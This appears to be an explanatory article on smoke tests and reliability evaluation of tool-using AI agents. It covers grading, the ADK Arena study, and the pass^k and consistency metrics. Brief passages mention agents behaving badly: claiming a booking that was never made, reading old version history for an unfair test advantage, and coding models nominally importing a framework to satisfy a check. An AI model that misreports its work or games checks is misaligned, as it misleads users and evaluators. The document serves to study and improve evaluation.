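# Smoke tests and production evaluation of prompt-driven AI agents

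## What a smoke test is and how agents are evaluated

A smoke test is a quick, shallow check that a system runs at all, made before fuller testing. For an AI agent, it usually consists of one or a few easy tasks, each run once, to see that the agent starts, calls its tools and returns something sensible. The prompt-driven agents covered here are language models that use tools in a loop and whose behaviour depends largely on written instructions. A pass is easy to get and easy to overrate, since the same agent may fail on a second attempt, a longer job or an odd request.

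The term "smoke test" comes from electronics. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes a rudimentary check after a repair, in which the tester turns on the power and watches for sparks, smoke or other dramatic signs of failure. Programmers adopted the term for the first run of a program after it is built or critically changed. A board that smokes needs no further testing, but one that passes may still have less obvious faults.

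By the 1990s some software companies had turned the idea into a daily routine. McConnell (1996), in *Daily Build and Smoke Test*, described how teams at Microsoft and elsewhere compiled and linked every file into a working program each day, then ran a fairly simple check on the result. The check had to exercise the whole system, though not exhaustively, and a pass meant that the build was "stable enough to be tested more thoroughly". imbus' *The software testing technical terms* likewise defines a smoke test as one that covers the main functions of a system before planned testing begins.

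McConnell also expected the test to grow with the product. It might start by checking that the program can display "Hello, World", which takes seconds, and eventually run for an hour or more. Testing daily also made faults easier to trace, because if the product worked on day 17 and broke on day 18, something that happened in between must have broken it.

### One request through an agent

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software that runs this loop is the agent harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through an example in which a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

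The harness first assembles a prompt from the definitions of the available tools, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of what the agent may access on the user's machine, any instructions the user keeps on file, the current folder and, last, the user's request for a diagram. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the model's request and the command's output to the prompt, and sends it all to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call: "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

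One request can take hundreds of tool calls, and if the user replies, the next prompt also includes the earlier exchange. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. So when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step Bolin calls compaction.

A developer who edits the prompt can change the standing instructions, the wording of the tool descriptions and any extra messages placed before the user's request. The edit does not change the model, the code behind the tools, the loop, or a separate system message that OpenAI's servers supply. It also does not change the actual limits on the agent. For example, the prompt describes the sandbox that restricts Codex's shell commands, but rewording that description leaves the restrictions in place. An edit can still affect behavior that its author did not have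 in mind. The harness resends the prompt at every step, so a line written to stop the agent from deleting files may also influence how it renames them.

### Tasks, trials and outcomes

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines most of the vocabulary for testing such a system. A task is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria, such as booking a given passenger on a given flight. Each attempt at a task is a trial. Because a model's output varies from run to run, one task normally needs several trials. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends.

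The booking example shows why the last two need separate names. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation. A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded. A grader that reads only the closing message will pass the agent, while one that queries the database will catch the failure. A developer who runs a smoke test by checking only that the reply looks sensible can miss the same failure.

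Checking the outcome can still produce the wrong grade, because the criteria can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a simulated customer service benchmark after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. The loophole gave the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

A test suite is a collection of tasks run together. Separate software, called the evaluation harness, supplies the tasks, records the trials and adds up the grades. It always measures a model and an agent harness together, so a score for one pairing may not hold when the same model runs inside different software. Some suites measure what an agent can do, and these should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. A regression test checks whether something that used to work still works after a change. Its pass rate should be near 100%,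 and a drop is a warning. A smoke test that a team repeats after each edit is effectively a very small regression suite.

### What one easy run can reveal

Even a single trial takes a request through the main stages of the loop, so it exposes faults that break every run. Expired credentials stop the first call that needs them, and a removed or renamed tool causes the first task that depends on it to fail. The trial also reveals crashes and gross misreadings of the instructions, such as answering in English when told to answer in German. It exposes malformed tool calls, with the wrong parameters or syntax, which Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, list as a common cause of failure in production. They also describe agents that do not recognize that a task is complete and repeat themselves until something forces them to stop.

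Tests can find some of these faults without a live model. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that gives scripted replies, and compare the agent's recorded steps with the expected ones. The test then runs the same way every time and shows which component broke. However, it doesn't test the model itself, the part of the agent whose behaviour varies most.

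That variation also weakens the reasoning about day 17 and day 18. When an agent fails its smoke test the morning after a prompt edit, the edit may have caused the failure, or the agent may have been failing one time in five all along. Rerunning the test helps to tell these apart, but people seldom think to rerun a test that passed.

A pass leaves four things unsampled: repetition, length, rare inputs and accumulated state.

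An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts will pass a one-trial check half the time, so a single pass doesn't distinguish it from an agent that succeeds on 99 attempts in 100. Testers who care about consistency therefore report pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a task succeed.

Easy tasks also end after a few turns of the loop, while a real job may need dozens or hundreds. Every turn adds text to the prompt and can introduce an error. Anthropic notes that models recall information from their context less accurately as the context grows, though the decline is gradual and steeper for some models than for others.

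A smoke test contains only the inputs its author thought of, phrased as the author would phrase them. It is unlikely to include a customer with two accounts under one name or a form with an empty field.

State is the least obvious of the four. A smoke test normally starts from nothing, while users come back to old conversations, half-finished files and histories that the harness has already shortened. Codex compacts a conversation only above a certain length, so a short test never runs the compaction code. Anthropic advises a clean environment for every trial because leftovers distort the results. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. Clean starts make trials comparable, but they also remove the conditions under which some failures arise, so a tester who wants old state in the test has to write it into the task.

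### Offline and production evaluation

Smoke tests and larger suites are both offline evaluations, which use prepared tasks and no real users. Production evaluation measures the agent on real use, either live or by replaying recorded traffic. Anthropic compares the main methods roughly as follows.

| Method | Strengths | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on prepared tasks | Can run on every change, at scale and without risk to users; reproducible | Take work to build and maintain; give false confidence if the tasks do not resemble real use |
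| Production monitoring | Shows real behaviour at scale; catches faults that prepared tasks miss | Users meet the fault first; signals are noisy and come without a correct answer to grade against |
| A/B tests (two versions on randomly divided users) | Measure effects on users while controlling for other influences | Need traffic and days or weeks; cover only changes already deployed; say little about causes |
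| User feedback | Brings up problems nobody anticipated, with real examples | Sparse and self-selected; skewed towards severe faults; rarely explains what went wrong |
| Transcript review | Finds subtle faults; gives reviewers a feel for how the agent fails | Slow and uneven; does not scale |

The comparison draws on Anthropic's work with its own products and customers, not on a controlled study, but the central trade-off does not depend on that evidence. Developers know the right answers in an offline test but have to guess what users will ask, while in production they see real questions, mostly without known right answers.

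Anthropic advises layering evaluation methods so that one catches what another misses. This works as long as the methods don't all miss the same faults. For example, if an agent politely confirms a flight it never booked, the passenger may well leave a good rating, and a monitor that counts completed conversations records a success. An A/B test on the same measure could even favour the version that invents more bookings. Somebody finds the fault when they check the database, or the passenger finds it at the airport.

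### How teams with deployed agents test them

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of practice. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, collected between April and November 2025. Of the responses, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot phase, and only 31 of those answered the optional question about evaluation methods. Among the 31, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rule-based checks. The paper concludes that agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% may include teams that rely more on other methods. The interviews do support the paper's conclusion. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge paired it with human review, and 15 of the 20 had no set of test tasks with expected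 answers, relying instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

Of 60 agent systems, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. If an agent proposes an action after four steps and an engineer has to approve it, a smoke test of one easy trial covers much of the length of a real run, and the engineer has a chance to catch a bad result. The same test is much weaker evidence of how an agent performs when it works alone for an afternoon. Human review can also miss errors, and one team with an AI insurance agent learned of them only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

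Pan and colleagues warn against reading these results as fixed estimates of prevalence. Respondents probably skewed towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The models that teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, have since had several successors, and agents may now run for more steps than the 2025 counts show.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in early 2025. Their practices ranged from "vibe checks", in which someone reads a few outputs and judges whether they seem right, to systematic evaluation. Several teams could not act on their results because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, document retrieval or the model. The paper also summarises an earlier study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, in which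 manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and many teams had no effective method for systems with varying output beyond "basic health checks", which are smoke tests.

It is debatable whether this is a failing. Van der Maden and colleagues see vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and would support them and make them more systematic rather than replace them. Anthropic says that manual testing and intuition take a team surprisingly far, but break down once an agent is in production and growing, when users report that it feels worse and the team can't verify the complaint. These views can both be right, because reading outputs is a good way to discover what can go wrong but doesn't reliably show whether a particular edit made it go wrong more often.

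The most recent evidence comes from code instead of interviews. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub. The projects mostly validated basic functions and restricted high-risk actions. They rarely tested boundary conditions, hostile inputs or failures that unfold over several tool calls. In 152 of them, the agent had several routes to similar capabilities, such as a command line, a browser and add-on tools, so a safeguard on one route might not cover the others; a smoke test typically tests only one of them. Public repositories show which tests and safeguards exist, not how well they work, and they leave out whatever companies run in private.

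## Agents that passed a smoke test and failed the benchmark

In *ADK Arena*, published in June 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues from Ohio State University and Microsoft put several hundred agents through a smoke test and then through full benchmarks. They wanted to compare agent development kits, which are software frameworks that supply ready-made parts of an agent, such as the loop and the handling of tool calls. They collected 51 of these kits for Python, including LangChain, CrewAI and Haystack. Although smoke tests were not their subject, the experiment gives unusually direct evidence about them because the same agents have both a result on quick checks and a score on 50 graded tasks.

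Writing agents by hand for 51 frameworks would take a long time and favour the frameworks the programmers already knew, so the researchers gave the job to coding models. For each agent, the model read the framework's documentation and source code, wrote the agent as a single Python file, ran three checks on it and used the error messages to repair it, until the agent passed all three checks or five minutes ran out. GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, each wrote one agent for every combination of framework and benchmark. With four benchmarks, that made 408 agents. Whichever model had written it, every agent ran on GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model, in the benchmarks.

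SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair real bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete jobs on a command line. MCP-Atlas tests it on requests that it can answer only by finding and calling the right tools on a server. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) introduced the fourth benchmark, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and works in a company's systems on the customer's behalf.

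### The three checks

The first check, static analysis, examined the code without calling a model. It confirmed that the file compiled, contained the required entry function with two inputs, and really used the framework. The last condition was needed because coding models often import a framework, mention it once to satisfy the rule, and then do the work with ordinary web requests. A scanner also looked for more than 40 known mistakes, such as a network call with no time limit.

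The second check, the smoke test, ran the agent on a minimal prompt with a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, through a proxy that recorded every call the agent made to the model. To pass, the agent had to make at least one recorded call (two for MCP-Atlas) and return a non-empty answer that did not match any of a few known error strings. An agent that was still running after 45 seconds also passed if the proxy had recorded calls, because agents that work in a loop often need longer than that. This allowance also lets through an agent that never stops, which is one of the production faults that Kohl and colleagues describe.

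For the third check, the agent started one real benchmark task with the benchmark's own tools and environment. Software polled the proxy every two seconds for up to a minute and ended the run as soon as the expected behaviour appeared.

| Benchmark | Smoke test | Real task in the third check | Enough to pass the third check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | "Fix the TypeError" | A small bug fix in Django, a web framework | One model call and a non-empty patch |
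| τ²-bench | Three rounds of conversation | A customer-service conversation | Two model calls |
| MCP-Atlas | "What is the git status of the repository?" | A question about files and version history that needs several tools | Two model calls and one executed tool call |
| Terminal-Bench | "Create hello.txt" | An operation on a branch in git, a version-control program | Two model calls |

An agent could pass the SWE-bench version of all three checks by sending the bug report to the model once, saving the response as a patch, and stopping. The patch might change the wrong file, and the checks wouldn't detect it because none compares the result with a correct one. They test whether the agent runs, under conditions that get steadily closer to real use, but not whether it solves the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, which leaves correctness to the full benchmark. However,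 they overstate the third check when they write that it "guarantees" that an agent can get through the full benchmark without crashing, since an agent can pass it after one or two calls on one task.

### What the benchmarks added

Of the 408 agents, 232 (57%) passed all three checks. GPT-5.4 wrote 114 of these and Opus 4.6 wrote 118, so the two groups did about equally well on the checks. On the benchmarks, however, the GPT-written agents solved 22% of tasks on average (median 8%), while the Opus-written agents solved 41% (median 46%).

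Success rates also differed sharply between benchmarks. Among agents that ran, the median was 64% on τ²-bench, 39% on MCP-Atlas, 18% on SWE-bench and 14% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, 21 of the 36 GPT-written agents with a recorded score scored zero, compared with 6 of the 32 written by Opus. On Terminal-Bench, the counts were 19 of 32 and 2 of 34.

Haystack gives the cleanest comparison because both authors' agents passed the checks on all four benchmarks. AG2 is the only other framework where this happened. The input token counts below are averages per task, where tokens are the word fragments an agent sends to the model. They roughly measure how long an agent kept working, since the prompt grows with every turn of the loop.

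| Benchmark | GPT-written: tasks solved | GPT-written: input tokens | Opus-written: tasks solved | Opus-written: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0% | 41,500 | 36% | 702,300 |
| τ²-bench | 66% | 43,300 | 74% | 65,900 |
| MCP-Atlas | 8% | 1,000 | 44% | 76,100 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0% | 3,400 | 52% | 641,400 |

These gaps are too large to come from luck on individual tasks. On SWE-bench, one agent solved none of 50 tasks and the other solved 18, though both used the same framework and underlying model. Still, each row compares only one agent file from each author. GPT-5.4 might have written a better Haystack agent on a second attempt, so the pattern across frameworks is stronger evidence about the two authors than any single pair.

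Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the code each model wrote. GPT-5.4 often wrote a minimal agent that made a single model call and returned, while Opus 4.6 more often set up the framework's full loop, with registered tools and several turns. In Bolin's README example, a single-call agent would have stopped before reading the file but could still have passed the smoke test.

To fix a bug in unfamiliar software, an agent has to find the relevant file, read it, change it, run the tests and read the errors. An agent without a loop can't work through these steps. Huang and colleagues write that one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

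On τ²-bench the same agent can do well because the benchmark supplies the loop. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of agents' transcripts, describes how the agent receives either a tool call's result or the simulated customer's reply after each turn, then responds to it in the next. An agent that makes one model call per turn therefore gets as many calls as it has turns in the conversation. That fits the results for Haystack, where the two agents' token counts are close on τ²-bench but differ by a factor of 17 to almost 200 on the other three benchmarks.

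The τ²-bench scores may also be high because some tasks require the agent to do very little. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that in many tasks the company's policy requires the agent to refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged. This made some tasks very easy to pass in τ-bench, the benchmark's predecessor, where *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

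Something similar may have happened in *ADK Arena*. As well as the generated agents, *ADK Arena* tested five established coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, all running on Nano. Four of them scored exactly 46% on τ²-bench and the fifth scored 48%, although their average number of model calls per task ranged from about 2 to 52. This could happen if the agents passed mainly the tasks that need little action, or if there was a fault in the adapter, the software that connects an agent to the benchmark. In either case, the 66% for the GPT-written Haystack agent probably includes some tasks that required very little of it.

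### How far the diagnosis goes

The single-call explanation does not cover all the weak agents. The GPT-written AG2 agents also passed every check, but they solved 0% of the tasks on SWE-bench and 6% on Terminal-Bench. They used an average of about 541,000 input tokens per task on SWE-bench and 563,000 on Terminal-Bench, which is close to what the Opus-written Haystack agents used and far more than one short call would use. These agents evidently kept calling the model, so even if a loop is necessary for this kind of work, it isn't enough.

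Terminal-Bench raises a second difficulty because its third check required two model calls. An agent that always made exactly one call should have failed it, but the GPT-written Haystack agent passed and then scored zero, using about 3,400 input tokens per task. It may have made two or three short calls and given up, or it may have behaved differently on the test task than on the others. The broader diagnosis, that weak agents stopped far too early, fits this case better than the claim that they made exactly one call.

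Other zeros look more like crashes. The agents that GPT-5.4 wrote with Anthropic's framework passed all four sets of checks, then scored 0% on MCP-Atlas and averaged 67 input tokens per task. That is about 50 English words, hardly enough for the request, let alone the descriptions of some 20 tools that go with it. Most of these runs probably broke before the agent had properly started.

On τ²-bench, five agents on five different frameworks scored zero with nearly identical usage, about 1,800 input tokens and 800 output tokens per task. GPT-5.4 wrote two of them and Opus 4.6 wrote three. A shared fault that stopped the conversation early, either in the adapter or in a mistake all five agents made, seems more likely than five unrelated programs being incapable in the same way. One of the five, the CrewAI agent written by Opus, had passed its checks. Opus's CrewAI agents for the other three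 benchmarks solved between 30% and 56% of their tasks.

Token counts can't show which zeros are crashes, because the recording had gaps. The Opus-written AG2 agent solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with a recorded average of zero tokens, which is impossible. The transcripts would be better evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a low score can come from missing tools, conflicting instructions or an over-strict grader as easily as from lack of ability, and that only the logs show which. They cite benchmarks in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. The proxy in *ADK Arena* recorded the content of requests and responses and the sequence of tool calls, so the transcripts needed for this analysis should exist.

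A crash on the second task and an agent that gives up too early are equally bad for a developer who relies on a smoke test, since the test caught neither. But a crash may need only one corrected line, while an agent without a loop needs a new design.

### The small model and the missing scores

The GPT-written and Opus-written agents both ran on Nano, the weakest and cheapest member of its model family, so the model cannot explain the difference between their results. Nano is also not too weak for the tasks, since the five established coding agents used it to solve between 48% and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and between 16% and 46% of those in Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reports that Nano scored 46.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 56.1% on MCP-Atlas at its highest reasoning setting. These figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI used its own set-up, but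 they make it hard to attribute a score of zero to the model.

The choice of Nano limits how far the numbers apply to other models. A stronger model might narrow the gap between the two groups by recovering from clumsy code that makes Nano fail, or widen it by making better use of a good loop. Huang and colleagues used one model to isolate the effect of the framework, and estimate that running everything on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus would have cost about 40 times as much.

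The smoke test ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the benchmark on Nano, which is a separate weakness. A pass showed that the agent's code could handle DeepSeek's replies, but not that it could handle Nano's. The third check used the benchmark's configuration, but it stopped after a few calls. Teams make the same substitution when they run quick tests on a cheaper model than the one their users get.

Missing data affect the comparison between benchmarks more than the comparison between checks and scores. Each benchmark could have had 102 scores, one for each combination of framework and author, but MCP-Atlas has only 29. Its median of 39% describes only the small group of agents that got a score, while the τ²-bench median covers a much larger group. The two medians therefore don't show that MCP-Atlas is a little over half as tractable as τ²-bench. Within Haystack, where the Opus-written agents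 have all four scores, the MCP-Atlas score was slightly lower than the Terminal-Bench score, even though MCP-Atlas has the higher median overall.

The validation records don't quite match the benchmark scores either. There are about 240 scores but only 232 validated agents, so some agents evidently reached the benchmark without passing validation. GPT-5.4's LangChain agents passed on three of the four benchmarks, yet all four agents solved at least some tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that passing validation is "necessary but far from sufficient" for success. If the validation results and the scores describe the same files, the LangChain case counts against "necessary", because an agent that failed validation still solved tasks. This could easily happen if, for example, a slow agent missed the one-minute limit in the third check.

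The overall numbers also changed between versions of the study. In an abstract of *ADK Arena* for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, Huang, Li and colleagues reported that 23% of attempts to generate an agent failed, compared with 43% in the full paper. They also reported in the abstract that the generated agents solved only 2–14% of tasks, while established coding agents solved 32–82%. In both versions, most of the agents ran and most of those solved few tasks, but the percentages depend heavily on the details of the pipeline.

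In *Arena*, a smaller comparison, Milev and Kanagala ran six frameworks on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that orchestration written for a particular scenario brought no measurable benefit over a generic loop. Together with the Haystack results, this suggests that having a working loop matters much more than how elaborate the loop is, although six frameworks are a small sample.

### What a stricter quick check would need

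A simple check can catch some of the failures in *ADK Arena* by requiring the agent to use information it could get only from a tool, such as a word stored in a file named in the prompt. An agent that returns after one call, or that asks for the file but never reads the reply, cannot answer. The MCP-Atlas version of the third check came closest to this because it required an executed tool call, but it did not test what the agent did with the result. If the model did not try to use its tools, the validator issued a warning instead of failing the agent.

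Such a test would probably have stopped many of the minimal agents before the benchmark. It would also have changed what the coding models wrote, since they repaired their agents only until the checks passed. A coding model has no reason to add a loop when one call and a non-empty patch are enough to pass, and GPT-5.4 often didn't add one, though Opus 4.6 often did.

The third check would not have stopped the GPT-written AG2 agents, which may well have been able to read a file and repeat a word from it. To catch those, it would have to let its task run to the end and grade the outcome, which would take minutes instead of seconds. Even then, one graded task is too few to judge an agent by. The Opus-written Haystack agent solved 36% of the SWE-bench tasks, so it would fail a check with one randomly drawn task about two times in three, and the team would reject one of the better agents in the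 experiment. With ten such tasks, it would almost certainly solve at least one, while an agent that can't solve any of them would still score zero.

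## One success and repeated success: a study of agent reliability

An agent that passes a task once may fail it on the next attempt, even with the same task, model and harness. A single benchmark score doesn't show how often this happens. The Haystack agent that Opus 4.6 wrote solved 18 of 50 SWE-bench tasks. It may solve those 18 every time and the other 32 never, or it may have roughly a one-in-three chance on each of the 50. In the first case, a team could give the agent only the kinds of bug it can fix, but in the second, the team couldn't predict which bugs it would fix.

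Repeated trials distinguish an agent that can succeed once from one that succeeds repeatedly. Testers report both pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its trials. Over three trials, its chance of succeeding every time is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The two measures are equal for a single trial, and the gap between them widens as k grows.

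### Averaging and estimating

The 42% figure is correct for a single task, or for a suite in which every task has the same success rate. Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, so the tester has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on another. Its average success rate is 75%, but its pass^3 is 100% on the first task and 12.5% on the second, which averages to 56%. If an agent always solves three tasks in four and never solves the fourth, its average success rate and its pass^3 are both 75%. Cubing the average success rate gives the lowest pass^3 possible for that average.

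*E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in real software products, shows how much solving a task once differs from solving it every time. The model Kimi K3 succeeded on 73.8% of its trials. It solved 87.6% of the tasks in at least one of three trials and 58.8% in all three, so it never solved about 12% and solved about 29% in some trials but not others. The 58.8% is higher than the 40% expected if every trial had the same, independent chance of success. GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% of the tasks at least once and 57.6% every time.

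A tester doesn't know an agent's true success rate on a task, only that it succeeded in c of n recorded trials. The standard estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With four successes in five trials, there are ten ways to choose three trials, and four of them exclude the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the matching estimate for pass@k, 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k). It also shows that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives figures that are consistently too low.

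Both estimates need at least k trials, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the trials must be independent and n must be reasonably large relative to k. Independence is easy to lose by accident. Five trials run in the same minute on the same overloaded server may all fail together, which makes the agent look both worse and more consistent than it is.

The older measure, pass@k, suits a program that writes many candidate solutions and keeps one that passes the tests. A customer service agent can't make several attempts and keep the best one, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k. At the time, GPT-4o solved under half of the benchmark's tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those scores are now out of date, but other benchmarks have adopted the measure. It can also distinguish agents whose pass@k scores are similar. According to *ToolBottleneckBench*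 (2026), scores on APIFlow-Bench span 7 percentage points when the best of five attempts counts, and 44 points when all five must succeed.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University took a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

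| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs agree in their result, their mix of actions, the order of those actions, and their cost and time |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives reworded requests, changed data formats and faults in the tools |
| Predictability (3) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

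Outcome consistency, the metric closest to pass^k, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a number that doesn't simply repeat the accuracy score. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04.

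Outcome consistency can stay the same even when a model improves greatly. If a model goes from one success in five on a task to four in five, its pass^3 rises from under 1% to 51%, but its outcome consistency is 0.36 both before and after, and would be lower at any point in between. Five runs are also a small sample for measuring consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because some sets of five runs come out lopsided by chance.

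Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where available. Much of the variation must therefore come from other sources, such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in varying order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

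Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper explains this by saying that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. Another possibility is that small models fail the same tasks every time, which the metric scores as perfect consistency. The paper uses this second explanation for a separate result, that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

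### Reworded requests, changed formats and broken tools

Each robustness test compares an agent's accuracy under a disturbance with its normal accuracy. A score of 1 means the disturbance did not lower accuracy.

In the test of reworded requests, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A question about the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". On τ-bench, the simulated customer also kept up the casual style for the rest of the conversation. This test separated the models more than the other two did. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. An airline agent chooses from only a few valid actions, so it may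 still pick the right one after a slight misreading, while on the open web the same misreading can start an entirely different search. Some of the loss may also come from rewordings that changed the meaning of a task. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the meaning, but the only filter the paper describes removed formatting debris and very short versions.

The format test changed how data looked without changing what it meant. In the airline system, for instance, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. Most models scored near the maximum.

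The agents did about as well when the researchers injected tool faults such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections into 20% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle "genuine technical failures" gracefully yet do worse when a request is rephrased. However, the code in their appendix suggests a much milder test. After triggering a fault, the software automatically retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls. On a task with ten tool calls, four runs in five would contain no visible fault. If the experiment ran as printed, the high scores mostly reflect the software's retries and are weak evidence of how well the agents handle faults.

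Inconsistency would matter less if agents could flag their own failures. To test whether they can, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, which means that tasks they rated at 80% succeeded closer to 80% of the time. Giving successes higher ratings than failures is harder. An agent that rates every answer at 70% may be right on average, but a user can't tell from its ratings which answers to check. This ability improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave ratings that would be much help in deciding which cases to hand to a person.

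The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that better models do not automatically become more reliable. Outcome consistency supports this directly, but the overall score is weaker evidence because two-ninths of it comes from the format and fault tests, where most models were already close to the maximum and had little room to improve. Outcome consistency, which a user who repeats a request would notice first, makes up one-ninth of the score.

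### Three sources of variation

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of inconsistency in a different kind of agent, one that operates a desktop computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of such work, at least once in ten runs, and about 36% in all ten. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

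Dividing pass^3 by the ordinary success rate in their three-run results gives an estimate of how likely an agent is to pass a randomly chosen task twice more after passing it once. The figure is 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi K2.5. A developer who sees Kimi K2.5 pass once and assumes it will pass the next two runs would be wrong about 30% of the time.

The researchers tested three possible causes: randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan that the agent picks.

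To remove randomness, the researchers ran three smaller open models at temperature zero, on software that keeps other traffic on the server from affecting the model's arithmetic. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. When each model also had to follow one fixed plan, Qwen's share returned to 21.9% and OpenCUA's rose slightly further, but UI-TARS lost most of its gain. Every model still solved more tasks in an average run than in all three, so some variation remained, presumably from the computer itself, where a window may open slightly later in one run than in another. The researchers suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt to such small differences, which would explain Qwen's loss but not the other two models' gains.

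They also varied the desktop in ways that should not matter, such as its wallpaper, cursor size, icons and time zone. Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell by 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi's hardly changed.

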